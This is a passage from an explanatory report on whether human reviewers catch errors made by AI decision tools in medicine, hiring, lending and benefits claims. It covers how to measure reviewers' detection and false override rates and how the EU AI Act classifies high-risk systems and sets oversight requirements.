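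Most of the skin physicians' false overrides came from keeping their first answer. In 171 cases, CORA was right and the physician's first answer was wrong, and the physician kept that answer in 61 of them. The knee clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis before they gave their own. That difference might explain some of the gap, though the tasks and tools also differed.

The sources had a mixed effect. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one source supported it and in 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported CORA's answer. Those numbers are small, and part of the difference may arise because physicians who find an answer persuasive read its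 sources more generously.

CORA cited general medical literature, which can be accurate but not apply to the question. A benefits tool could likewise cite the correct income rule but miscalculate the claimant's income. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) offers some support for giving people something to check. Physicians made fewer mistakes overall, counting both trust in wrong outputs and distrust of right ones, when the AI used tools in a way they could verify.

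### Hiring and lending

The largest of these experiments outside medicine concerned discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 other people do timed addition and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

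About a third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed the generic AI as much as the fair one. Those who chose alone somewhat favoured women, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

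These people were reluctant to take the AI's advice, yet they still absorbed its bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI throughout.

This may be partly because nobody can see discrimination in a single pair of candidates. A man with a better interview score may deserve the job, and the problem appears only when men keep being chosen. The professionals also had a financial reason to ignore the warning, because the generic AI predicted performance better. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

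EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that publicised the research, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for people who see only a summary of each applicant. Recruiters who can telephone a referee might do better, since the participants had no facts about the applicants that the generic AI lacked. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI in the early stages of hiring, found that the quality of decisions depended on how intensively people checked the tool's output.

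### When two are better than one

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance on decisions but raised it on creative tasks. The combination did better than either alone when the AI was no better than the people, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

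Comparing physicians who use a tool with the tool alone is a demanding test. CORA raised the skin physicians' accuracy by almost 12 points, but they still scored five points below CORA alone. The 12-point gain matters to a clinic deciding whether to give its physicians the tool, while the five-point gap matters to someone considering whether to let the tool decide.

Newer studies have mostly found the same pattern. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians with access gained very little of its advantage. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians with AI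 did not clearly beat the AI alone in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians using GPT-4 in a trial on managing patients' care also did not clearly beat the model alone, though they scored higher than physicians without it and took longer.

The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for a caseworker to improve on it. Suppose a tool decides 95 of every 100 claims correctly, a caseworker decides 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 23 claims, and the tool will be right about 19 of those. If the caseworker always follows her own judgment, only 80 decisions will be correct. To improve on the tool, she has to overturn more of the four decisions it got wrong than of the 19 it got right.

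She can do that if she has information the tool lacks. The knee clinicians could read each patient's medical history, while the AI worked from the scan. Clinicians without training in sports medicine were right 79% of the time alone and 95.5% of the time with the AI, compared with 91% for the AI alone. The history is probably not the only reason, since people and software may also misread different scans. In the warehouse worker's case, the employer's letter is the information the tool lacks.

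A tool can also show advice only when it is likely to help. Using a simulation based on their results, the researchers in the knee experiment estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis for the 16 riskiest scans would have cut the cases in which it misled clinicians by 42%, and clinicians' total mistakes by 9%. They did not test this on clinicians. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding weak predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the tool, but that showing every prediction was better when the tool was more accurate.

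People may also fail to use good advice because they distrust it. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. It is strongest among highly trained experts. Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same office, and a manager who reduces one by telling staff to trust the tool more or less will tend to worsen the other.

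Most of these experiments used models weaker than current ones. Better models should make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely see one may stop looking. None of the experiments shows whether these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of fewer errors.

### The case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green starts from findings like these to argue that governments require people to oversee algorithms without evidence that people can do it. In passages quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he calls the result a "loophole" that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm, and says that oversight policies legitimise such tools. A promise that somebody will check each decision can make an agency more willing to buy a tool it would otherwise have rejected as too inaccurate, and the checker gets the blame when the checking fails.

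Green proposes that, before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. An article in The Parliament Magazine makes the narrower proposal that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. The article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after repeated use and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

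Green's proposal has the strength of putting the burden on the people who choose the tool and set the caseload, but it is difficult to meet because good evidence has to come from the place where the tool will be used. The knee clinicians' 67% is weak evidence of what caseworkers would catch in a benefits office, so the office would need a trial with its own staff and claims before adopting a tool. Supporters of automation could add that the old process never had to pass such a test. If unaided caseworkers wrongly refuse 150 people a month, delaying a tool that would cut this to 100 also does harm. A fair test would therefore compare the tool and its reviewers with the process they would replace.

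The EDPS's 2025 report is less hostile to oversight but questions many of the assumptions organisations make about it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the mistaken ones. The two about the tool are that it will operate only in conditions its designers planned for, and that it will refer unusual cases to a person. Both assumptions can be wrong. A benefits tool can give a high-confidence score to a claimant unlike anyone in its training data, and the caseworker will see nothing odd about the number.

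The other assumptions are that automation doesn't influence people's judgment, that people and machines naturally complement each other, that people can always override the machine, and that explanations are enough for effective oversight. The experiments with radiologists and recruiters contradict the first, and Vaccaro's results contradict the second. The EDPS points to Poland's job centres as evidence on the third. Advisers there could formally change an algorithm's classification of job seekers between 2014 and 2019, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from doing so effectively. The evidence against relying on explanations includes the biased X-ray models whose heatmaps gave clinicians little help.

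The EDPS recommends enough time, training, a culture that supports disagreement, regular audits, sampling and a second reviewer for critical decisions. These measures are sensible, but some have weaker evidence behind them than the EDPS's account of the problem. The physicians in Qazi's study had 20 hours of training and still did worse with bad advice. A second reviewer adds little if she sees the same recommendation and trusts it for the same reasons.

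Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important than individual review. This would appeal to a bank that makes thousands of credit decisions a day. Senior managers, unlike loan officers, can also withdraw a model, hire more staff or lower a target. But they can act only if somebody discovers the errors, and a borrower who is wrongly denied a loan still needs someone to correct that decision. Senior accountability can therefore replace a routine signature on every file, but not all checking of individual cases.

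### What the defenders can show

Defenders of human review reply that many experiments deprive people of what they need to do it well. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians can't meaningfully supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence. The participants treating an imaginary disease had no knowledge of it, the recruiters had only a few lines about each applicant, and the physicians assessing heart sounds had only the recording.

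The best evidence for this reply comes from people who had information besides the tool's answer. The Allegheny call workers had the family's records, and the knee clinicians had the patient's history. Both groups were far from perfect, but they did much better than a reviewer who has only the tool's answer and a vague sense that it might be wrong.

Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who didn't. The researchers could barely tell the two sets apart, and took this as strong evidence that physicians had not copied the chatbot's content. This is reassuring about blind copying, but it doesn't show whether physicians caught the chatbot's errors, because those who carefully rejected bad advice and those who ignored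 all the chatbot's advice could have written the same notes.

On balance, the evidence supports Green's doubts about oversight in which a person just sees a recommendation and clicks a button. It doesn't support the stronger view that people can't oversee these tools at all. As with overrides, reviewers do best when they have a document to check the tool's output against and time to read it. An overseer, rather than a reviewer of single cases, should look for bias that is visible only across hundreds of cases.

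Policymakers should also stop relying on review to make up for a poor tool. If the benefits office's tool wrongly recommended refusing 400 people instead of 100, and caseworkers caught two-thirds of those errors, about 130 people would still lose money they were entitled to. That is more than the 100 who would lose it if the office used the tool with fewer errors and nobody checked it.

The office also cannot assume that its caseworkers catch errors at the same rate as radiologists or dermatologists. In 250 hours of review a month, they might catch 70 of the 100 wrong refusals or only 20. To find out, the office has to test them on claims whose correct answers it already knows.

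## Measuring whether human review works

A caseworker who checks the tool's recommendations has much the same task as a doctor who reads screening scans. Most of what she sees is fine, and she has to find the exceptions without raising too many false alarms. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight this way, using signal detection theory. The theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports an error when she has some evidence of one.

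The EDPS calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and Gaube and colleagues judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By either standard, even a careful reviewer is ineffective if she causes more harm than she prevents.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let p be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. Among N outputs, pN are wrong and (1 − p)N are right. Reviewers remove d × pN errors and create f × (1 − p)N new ones. Review therefore removes more errors than it adds only if d × p is greater than f × (1 − p), which rearranges to:

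d/f > (1 − p)/p

This assumes a claim has only two possible answers, so that overturning a wrong refusal always produces the right decision. If the caseworker also sets an amount, she can replace one wrong answer with another, so d should count only overrides that end in a correct decision.

In the benefits office, 100 of the 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong, so p is 0.1 and d must be more than nine times f. Suppose two reviewers each handle a month's refusals.

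| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals corrected, out of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Sound refusals overturned, out of 900 | 45 | 65 |
| d/f | 12 | 5.5 |
| Total overrides | 105 | 105 |
| Errors left | 85 | 125 |

Reviewer A leaves fewer errors than the office would have if it followed every recommendation, while Reviewer B leaves 25 more. Both override 105 times, and that many overrides could leave anywhere from five errors to 205. If a manager worried about rubber-stamping told staff to override at least 10% of recommendations, both reviewers would meet the target. An override rate close to zero is more informative, because someone who overrides five times can't have corrected more than five errors.

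A log of overrides is still useful because it lists which files to recheck. If the office fully re-investigates each reviewer's 105 overrides, it learns that A was right 60 times and wrong 45, and that B was right 40 times and wrong 65. That is enough to know whether each reviewer does more good than harm. At an hour a file, the check takes 105 hours per reviewer, and the office doesn't have to open the 895 refusals that the reviewer accepted. But to learn the detection rate, the office also needs to know how many errors the reviewer missed, and those are among the 895.

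### Better tools need better reviewers

If the office buys a better tool and only 1% of its recommended refusals are wrong, d must exceed 99 times f for review to reduce errors. At her old rates, reviewer A would correct six of the ten errors in 1,000 refusals but wrongly overturn about 50 of the 990 sound ones. That would leave about 54 errors, compared with ten without review. To break even while catching 60% of the errors, she could overturn no more than six sound refusals. Reviewers as good as the clinicians who checked knee scans would only roughly break even.

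A real caseworker would probably object less often once she noticed that the tool was nearly always right. But people also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

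The errors a better tool leaves may also be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial face recognition programs. Each volunteer compared 12 pairs of photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom a program would have wrongly matched at one of three security settings, and three showed the same person. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest setting and 21% of those from the strictest. A strict setting produces fewer false matches, but the people in them look more alike.

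Human review can substantially reduce false matches, as Edakoth and colleagues conclude, but their volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches. With a detection rate of 79% and a false override rate of 33%, review would reduce total errors only if at least about 30% of the program's matches were false. The experiment probably overstates the false override rate, because the researchers chose the genuine pairs that the programs scored as least similar and counted "not sure" as a rejection. Most pairs showed different people, which may also have encouraged volunteers to say "different".

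At the strictest setting, volunteers missed nearly twice the share of false matches with one program as with another of similar accuracy. An office choosing between two tools should therefore compare the tools' error rates and also test each tool with the office's own reviewers.

Reviewers can do more good by concentrating on files that are more likely to contain errors. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 wrong refusals were among the 200 files where the tool was least confident. For overrides to reduce errors in that group, d has to exceed only 2.3 times f, compared with 19 times f among the other 800 files. If A kept the same rates but overrode only in the doubtful group, she would leave about 71 errors instead of 85. B would leave about 86 instead of 125. But the 40 people wrongly refused in the confident group would then have no chance of a correction. A fairer rule would let caseworkers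 override there too but require stronger evidence, such as a dated document.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The calculation so far treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal does w times as much harm, review does more good than harm when:

d/f > (1 − p)/(w × p)

If the benefits office sets w at 3, d needs to be only three times f, and reviewer B passes. She prevents 40 wrongful refusals and causes 65 wrongful payments, so she is worth having if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment. The office should choose the weight before it sees the results, because afterwards it can usually find one that makes its review look worthwhile.

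The weight also affects how readily staff should object. Signal detection theory gives a score for sensitivity, z(d) − z(f), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A score of zero means guessing. Reviewer A scores 1.9 and reviewer B 1.2. Under the theory's simplest assumptions, A could object more or less readily without any change in her sensitivity, with these results:

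| How readily A overrides | Wrong refusals corrected | Sound refusals overturned | Errors left | Harm, with a wrongful refusal counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than now | 40 | 14 | 74 | 194 |
| As now | 60 | 45 | 85 | 165 |
| More than now | 80 | 131 | 151 | 191 |

Without review, the office would make 100 errors, with a weighted harm of 300. If a manager tells A to be more sceptical, her detection rate rises from 60% to 80%, but she makes 66 more errors in total. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the cautious version of A is best, although she misses most of the wrongful refusals. If wrongful refusals count three times as much, A should carry on as she is. Better evidence on the screen would help whatever the weighting, because it would raise her sensitivity.

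### What the hours buy

At two minutes a file, reviewing 1,000 refusals takes 33 hours a month. At 20 minutes, it takes 333 hours, or the work of a little more than two full-time employees. If caseworkers perform like reviewer B at two minutes and like reviewer A at 20, the extra 300 hours prevent 40 errors, half of them wrongful refusals and half wrongful payments. That is seven and a half hours of review for each error prevented. An office can decide whether this is worth the time only if it has measured the detection and false override rates at both speeds.

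Some real timings fall between these two. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that experienced staff in one American state needed under five minutes to check only the income in a food-assistance claim, and about seven and a half for a broader check. The paper also simulates an arrangement in which AI checks the caseworker's decision and flags specific discrepancies for a second person. Choosing claims by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags.

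That advantage held across a wide range of assumptions, but the simulation assumed the reviewers' success rates rather than measuring them. It gave reviewers ten minutes and a 50% chance of correcting the errors when they searched part of a file, and five minutes and an 80% chance when they checked an AI flag. The simulated reviewers could only correct an error or leave it alone, so their false override rate was zero. Before relying on the result, a state would need to measure how often its own reviewers turn a correct payment into a wrong one.

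### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure whether reviewers catch errors is to give them wrong outputs on purpose. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a Texas crime laboratory, has sent its own analysts fake cases since 2015. For a drink-driving case, staff from a separate quality division put blood with a known alcohol level into a standard police kit, invent a suspect and submit the kit through the police property room. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the division submitted 973 such samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

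A benefits office could do something similar with old claims that it has fully re-investigated. A test team would change the names, attach a wrong recommendation to some claims and a sound one to others, and put them all in the ordinary queue. The wrong recommendations should be mistakes the tool has actually made, since invented ones may be easier to spot. The software would block any letters or payments on these claims. Someone would also have to answer the phone as the claimant, because otherwise the caseworkers who check most thoroughly would be the first to discover the test.

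The share of planted files that are wrong also matters. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests, and they missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed. The two readings differed in setting as well as in how common cancer was, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Either way, a declared test with many errors would have made the service look much better than it was.

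To keep the share of wrong refusals at 10%, the benefits office would have to plant nine sound recommendations for every wrong one. If it added 100 files a month, staff would spend about 33 extra hours a month on them at 20 minutes each, and would see 100 planted errors in ten months. If they caught 60, their true detection rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. That estimate is precise enough to judge the office as a whole, but if ten caseworkers shared the files, each would see only about ten planted errors, too few to rank them fairly.

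A software fault can provide an unplanned test of human review. The software fault in Allegheny County let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare how call workers treated correct and incorrect scores in real cases, and the workers could not have changed their behavior in response to a test because nobody had planned one. An office that finds a fault in its tool should save the wrong outputs and the decisions staff made using them before it corrects anything.

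### When people know they are being checked

*Blind testing in firearms* warns that forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A caseworker may likewise read more closely during a test week, then go back to signing quickly. Secret tests largely avoid this, but staff who discover them may feel tricked. The office should therefore tell everyone that some cases are planted, but not which ones.

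Even that announcement can change how people decide. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, told volunteers that many of the images they searched would contain planted targets, and gave feedback on those. In the more realistic of two experiments, volunteers found more of the real targets than under double reading, but they also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell images with targets from those without, was about the same.

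Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found a similar shift on a working platform where people label medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When the platform raised the share of such cells among the practice images from a fifth to a half, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. An office that thinks wrongful refusals are much worse than wrongful payments might want this effect. But it should treat the planted cases as training, because they no longer measure how staff would behave without them.

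People also adapt to the kind of mistake that a checker corrects. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied tennis officials after the sport introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reviews line calls. For balls within 20 millimetres of the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1. Within a match, officials shifted away from the kind of error that a review had just corrected. If the benefits office planted only wrong refusals, its staff would soon learn to approve more claims, so it needs to score them on sound refusals too.

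### Second reviews and decisions without the tool

In a blind second review, which needs no fake cases, another caseworker decides a sample of claims using only the documents, not the tool's recommendation or the first decision. Houston's laboratory does this for some firearms cases by withholding the first examiner's notes and conclusions, which the second examiner would normally see. When the two decisions differ, the office knows at least one is wrong and can investigate.

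Agreement is weaker evidence, because reviewers may make the same mistake. In an experiment that Epping and colleagues later reanalysed, students looked for cancerous cells in a set of images, knowing that only 10% showed one. On average they missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. An office therefore shouldn't treat the majority view of its reviewers as the right answer. American food assistance has a better method, which Chohlas-Wood used for his simulation. Each month, states draw a random sample of cases, and auditors go through the files, interview the households again and collect new information. This is expensive, but it can reveal errors that nobody could find from the original file.

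These checks don't show whether the office needs the tool. Reviewer A's 85 errors are fewer than the tool's 100, but she might have made only 70 without it. To find out, the office can store the tool's recommendations for all claims but show them to reviewers for only a randomly chosen half. It can then re-investigate claims from both halves and compare the error rates.

To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 8.5%, the office would need to recheck roughly 6,000 claims in each group, or a full year of recommended refusals. A smaller trial could still reveal a large difference. The best time for this comparison is when the office introduces the tool, because staff who have used it for years may decide differently without it than they did before.

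### Time, groups and later outcomes

Time per case is easy to record, and a very short time can prove that a review did not happen. For example, nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, the figure from the Cigna case. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review did happen, because the caseworker may have been on the phone about something else. Chen and Howe also cite research in which making people search for longer did not reduce the number of targets they missed.

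*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI programming agents, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people say they were, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the work, and effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with a planted defect. Time per case, clicks on documents and the length of written reasons are all measures of behavioural oversight.

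Review can work badly for one group even when the overall detection rate is much higher. Suppose 30 of the 100 wrong refusals concern self-employed people, and reviewer A corrects only six of them, along with 54 of the other 70. Her detection rate is 60% overall, but 20% for self-employed people and 77% for everyone else. The office should calculate both d and f for each group, although small groups need many months of data. Unfairness is harder to count than wrong sums because, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out, reviewers can't detect it until somebody chooses a standard, such as equal error rates for men and women or equal rates of refusal, and a tool can meet one standard and fail the other.

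Following up outcomes uses what happened to people, but the easiest outcomes to collect are appeals, and most people don't appeal. If only 5% of wrongly refused claimants appealed, reviewer A's 40 missed errors would lead to two appeals and B's 60 to three, while wrongful payments would lead to none. Random re-investigation doesn't depend on who complains, though its results arrive too late for some claimants.

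### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, ask how an auditor could establish that oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. They describe a range of methods. At one end, the auditor works through a checklist with items such as whether the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. At the other, the auditor observes overseers monitoring the system for a set time to see whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

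Checklists are quick and familiar, and they can reveal gaps that an employer could then fix. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's oversight article into questions for employers, including whether more than one person oversees each case and when it would be right not to use the system. But an office of reviewers like B could answer every question well and still make more mistakes than its tool.

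Experiments can show whether oversight works, but Langer, Lazar and Baum list serious drawbacks. Experiments need people who can design and interpret user studies, their results may not apply elsewhere, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after the software or the staff change. Small firms may not be able to afford them. But without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could find a justification afterwards for whatever it had done. European standards bodies are drafting a standard that covers testing for automation bias.

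One compromise they suggest is to run an experiment only when the checklist gives no clear result. That would miss the most worrying case, an office that passes the checklist easily but reviews badly. A safer approach would be a small test for every office, rechecking a sample of both overrides and accepted outputs. This needs no laboratory and little statistical skill, and the regulator could reserve full experiments for large or especially risky systems.

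Researchers have since tried parts of this range. Gaube and colleagues applied a template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that the division of responsibility between two designated overseers would be unclear. The template records who should do what but doesn't measure whether they catch errors. Edakoth and colleagues did measure this for face recognition, though with volunteers instead of working staff. They note that existing standards for testing biometric systems do not cover how well the software and its human reviewers perform together.

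*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as largely split between controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks and conceptual work. The most useful evidence for a benefits office would come from other offices that test their own reviewers and publish the detection and false override rates, along with how many outputs were wrong and how long staff had for each file. The office could then put its own values of p and w into the formula to see whether the same standard of review would help its claimants. It would have to test again whenever it replaced the tool, because reviewers who were good enough for the old tool might add errors to the new one's outputs.

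## What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on human oversight, logging and instructions for use apply only to high-risk systems, so whether the law requires the benefits office to organise its oversight in a particular way depends first on whether its tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first covers AI in products that need an outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The second covers the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, recruiting staff and judging whether someone is creditworthy.

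### A human decision does not change the category

An AI tool can be high-risk even if a caseworker decides every claim. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends only on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change (paragraph 70). The Commission treats human oversight as something a high-risk system needs in order to comply, so a supplier can't also use it to argue that the system isn't high-risk.

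The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A provider that advertises high-risk uses can't rely on terms of service that exclude them. If managers at the benefits office told caseworkers to ask a general-purpose chatbot whether to refuse claims, the office might unintentionally change the chatbot's intended purpose and so take on a provider's duties.

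A supplier cannot avoid the rules by dividing a tool into parts. Suppose it sells one module that reads tax records, another that estimates income and a third that turns the estimate into a red or green label. Under paragraph 75, the three count as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A document scanner linked to the tool can fall outside the system only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the assessment of individual claims.

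The Act's coverage has a larger gap, because it applies only to AI systems, meaning systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Even if the Act had applied in Australia and Michigan, it would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging or the logic trees in MiDAS. The Act would cover a tool that learned from past claims to estimate a probability, like the one in the benefits office.

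### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission reads these narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The examples below follow the Commission's draft.

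| Condition | Could be exempt | Would not be exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files scanned documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flags contradictions in a decision that a caseworker has completed | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Compares completed eligibility checks for quality control | Evaluates the staff who made the decisions |
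| Preparing for an assessment | Finds the legal provisions that bear on a claim | Recommends a decision on the claim |

The last row excludes most decision support. Under paragraph 108, a tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case plays a decisive role and is not merely preparatory. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider can't make a tool exempt just by requiring human review.

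A supplier could challenge this reading. The test in Article 6(3) is whether a system materially influences decisions, and the supplier could argue that a recommendation staff often reject has less influence than the draft guidelines assume. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. But the supplier's case would be hard to win, because experiments on automation bias show that a tool's advice tends to influence people even when they are reluctant to take it.

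The dispute hardly matters for most tools that assess people, because a system that profiles people can never use the exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. A tool that estimates whether the warehouse worker's income is above €1,200 a month profiles the worker, so it would remain high-risk even if it only displayed "83%" and recommended nothing.

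The provider decides whether an exemption applies. Before the tool goes on the market, the provider must document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database, where a buyer can check the claim. Market surveillance authorities can later reclassify the tool and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Self-assessment saves makers of harmless software a good deal of work, but a wrong assessment can go unnoticed until someone checks it, and in the meantime the oversight rules don't apply to the tool.

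The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems. The draft came out on 19 May, and the consultation ran until 23 July. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still calls them a draft, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded says the final version is planned for the end of 2026. These guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission has promised separate ones on what a high-risk system must do, so it has yet to explain in detail how it interprets the oversight rules.

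### Visibility

Article 14, the Act's main provision on oversight, first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The version on the European Commission's site then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. Two of these abilities concern visibility. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results (Article 14(4)(a)), and they must be able to interpret its output correctly (Article 14(4)(c)).

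Articles 12 and 13 provide some of the information that people overseeing an AI system need. Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that the provider and deployer can identify risks and monitor its operation.

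Together, these articles would require only part of what the case view showed for the warehouse worker's claim. If the provider knows that the tool often errs when income changes during the year, that warning belongs in the instructions, but the instructions could be in a manual that the caseworker never opens. Articles 12 to 14 don't expressly require the software to show how uncertain a particular recommendation is, or to put the employer's letter next to it. An authority could argue that nobody can interpret "83: refuse" correctly without these details, but a provider could answer that a sentence in the manual explaining the score is enough.

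The Act also requires less detailed logs than the one that exposed MiDAS. For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified each result. For a benefits tool, it does not expressly require a record of who decided, what the screen showed or why the person agreed. An office that wants to assess its reviewers has to ask the supplier for those fields.

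Another weakness is that Article 14(4) covers the overseer, who may not be the person deciding the claim. If the office assigns oversight to a safety officer who studies monthly reports, that officer must be able to understand the tool's limits, but the caseworker may still get only a score. The Act allows the office to avoid this by giving its caseworkers a formal oversight role alongside the safety officer.

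### Awareness of automation bias

Under Article 14(4)(b), overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term from psychology.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise this clause for requiring providers to enable awareness of the bias, not to reduce it. They ask whether the Act should have regulated the risk directly. They also argue that because the Act concentrates on providers, it does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. In the benefits office, the context includes a target of 42 files a day, which the software company does not set or see.

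Awareness is also hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a manual warns about automation bias, but can't easily tell whether a caseworker still has the warning in mind by her fortieth file. Even an explicit warning may not help, since it made no visible difference in the experiment on hiring and lending.

There are still arguments for the clause. Providers control important causes of automation bias, such as whether the form opens with "refuse" already selected. The Act also makes deployers responsible for choosing competent overseers and supporting them. A direct ban on the bias would be difficult to apply to a single decision, because the bias can be seen only across many.

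That suggests a duty to test, which would be easier to enforce than a duty to be aware. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards, the technical standards that help providers show compliance, should refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. This is practical because experts can revise a standard more easily than legislators can amend the Act. But the deployer would still have to test its own staff.

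### Override and stopping

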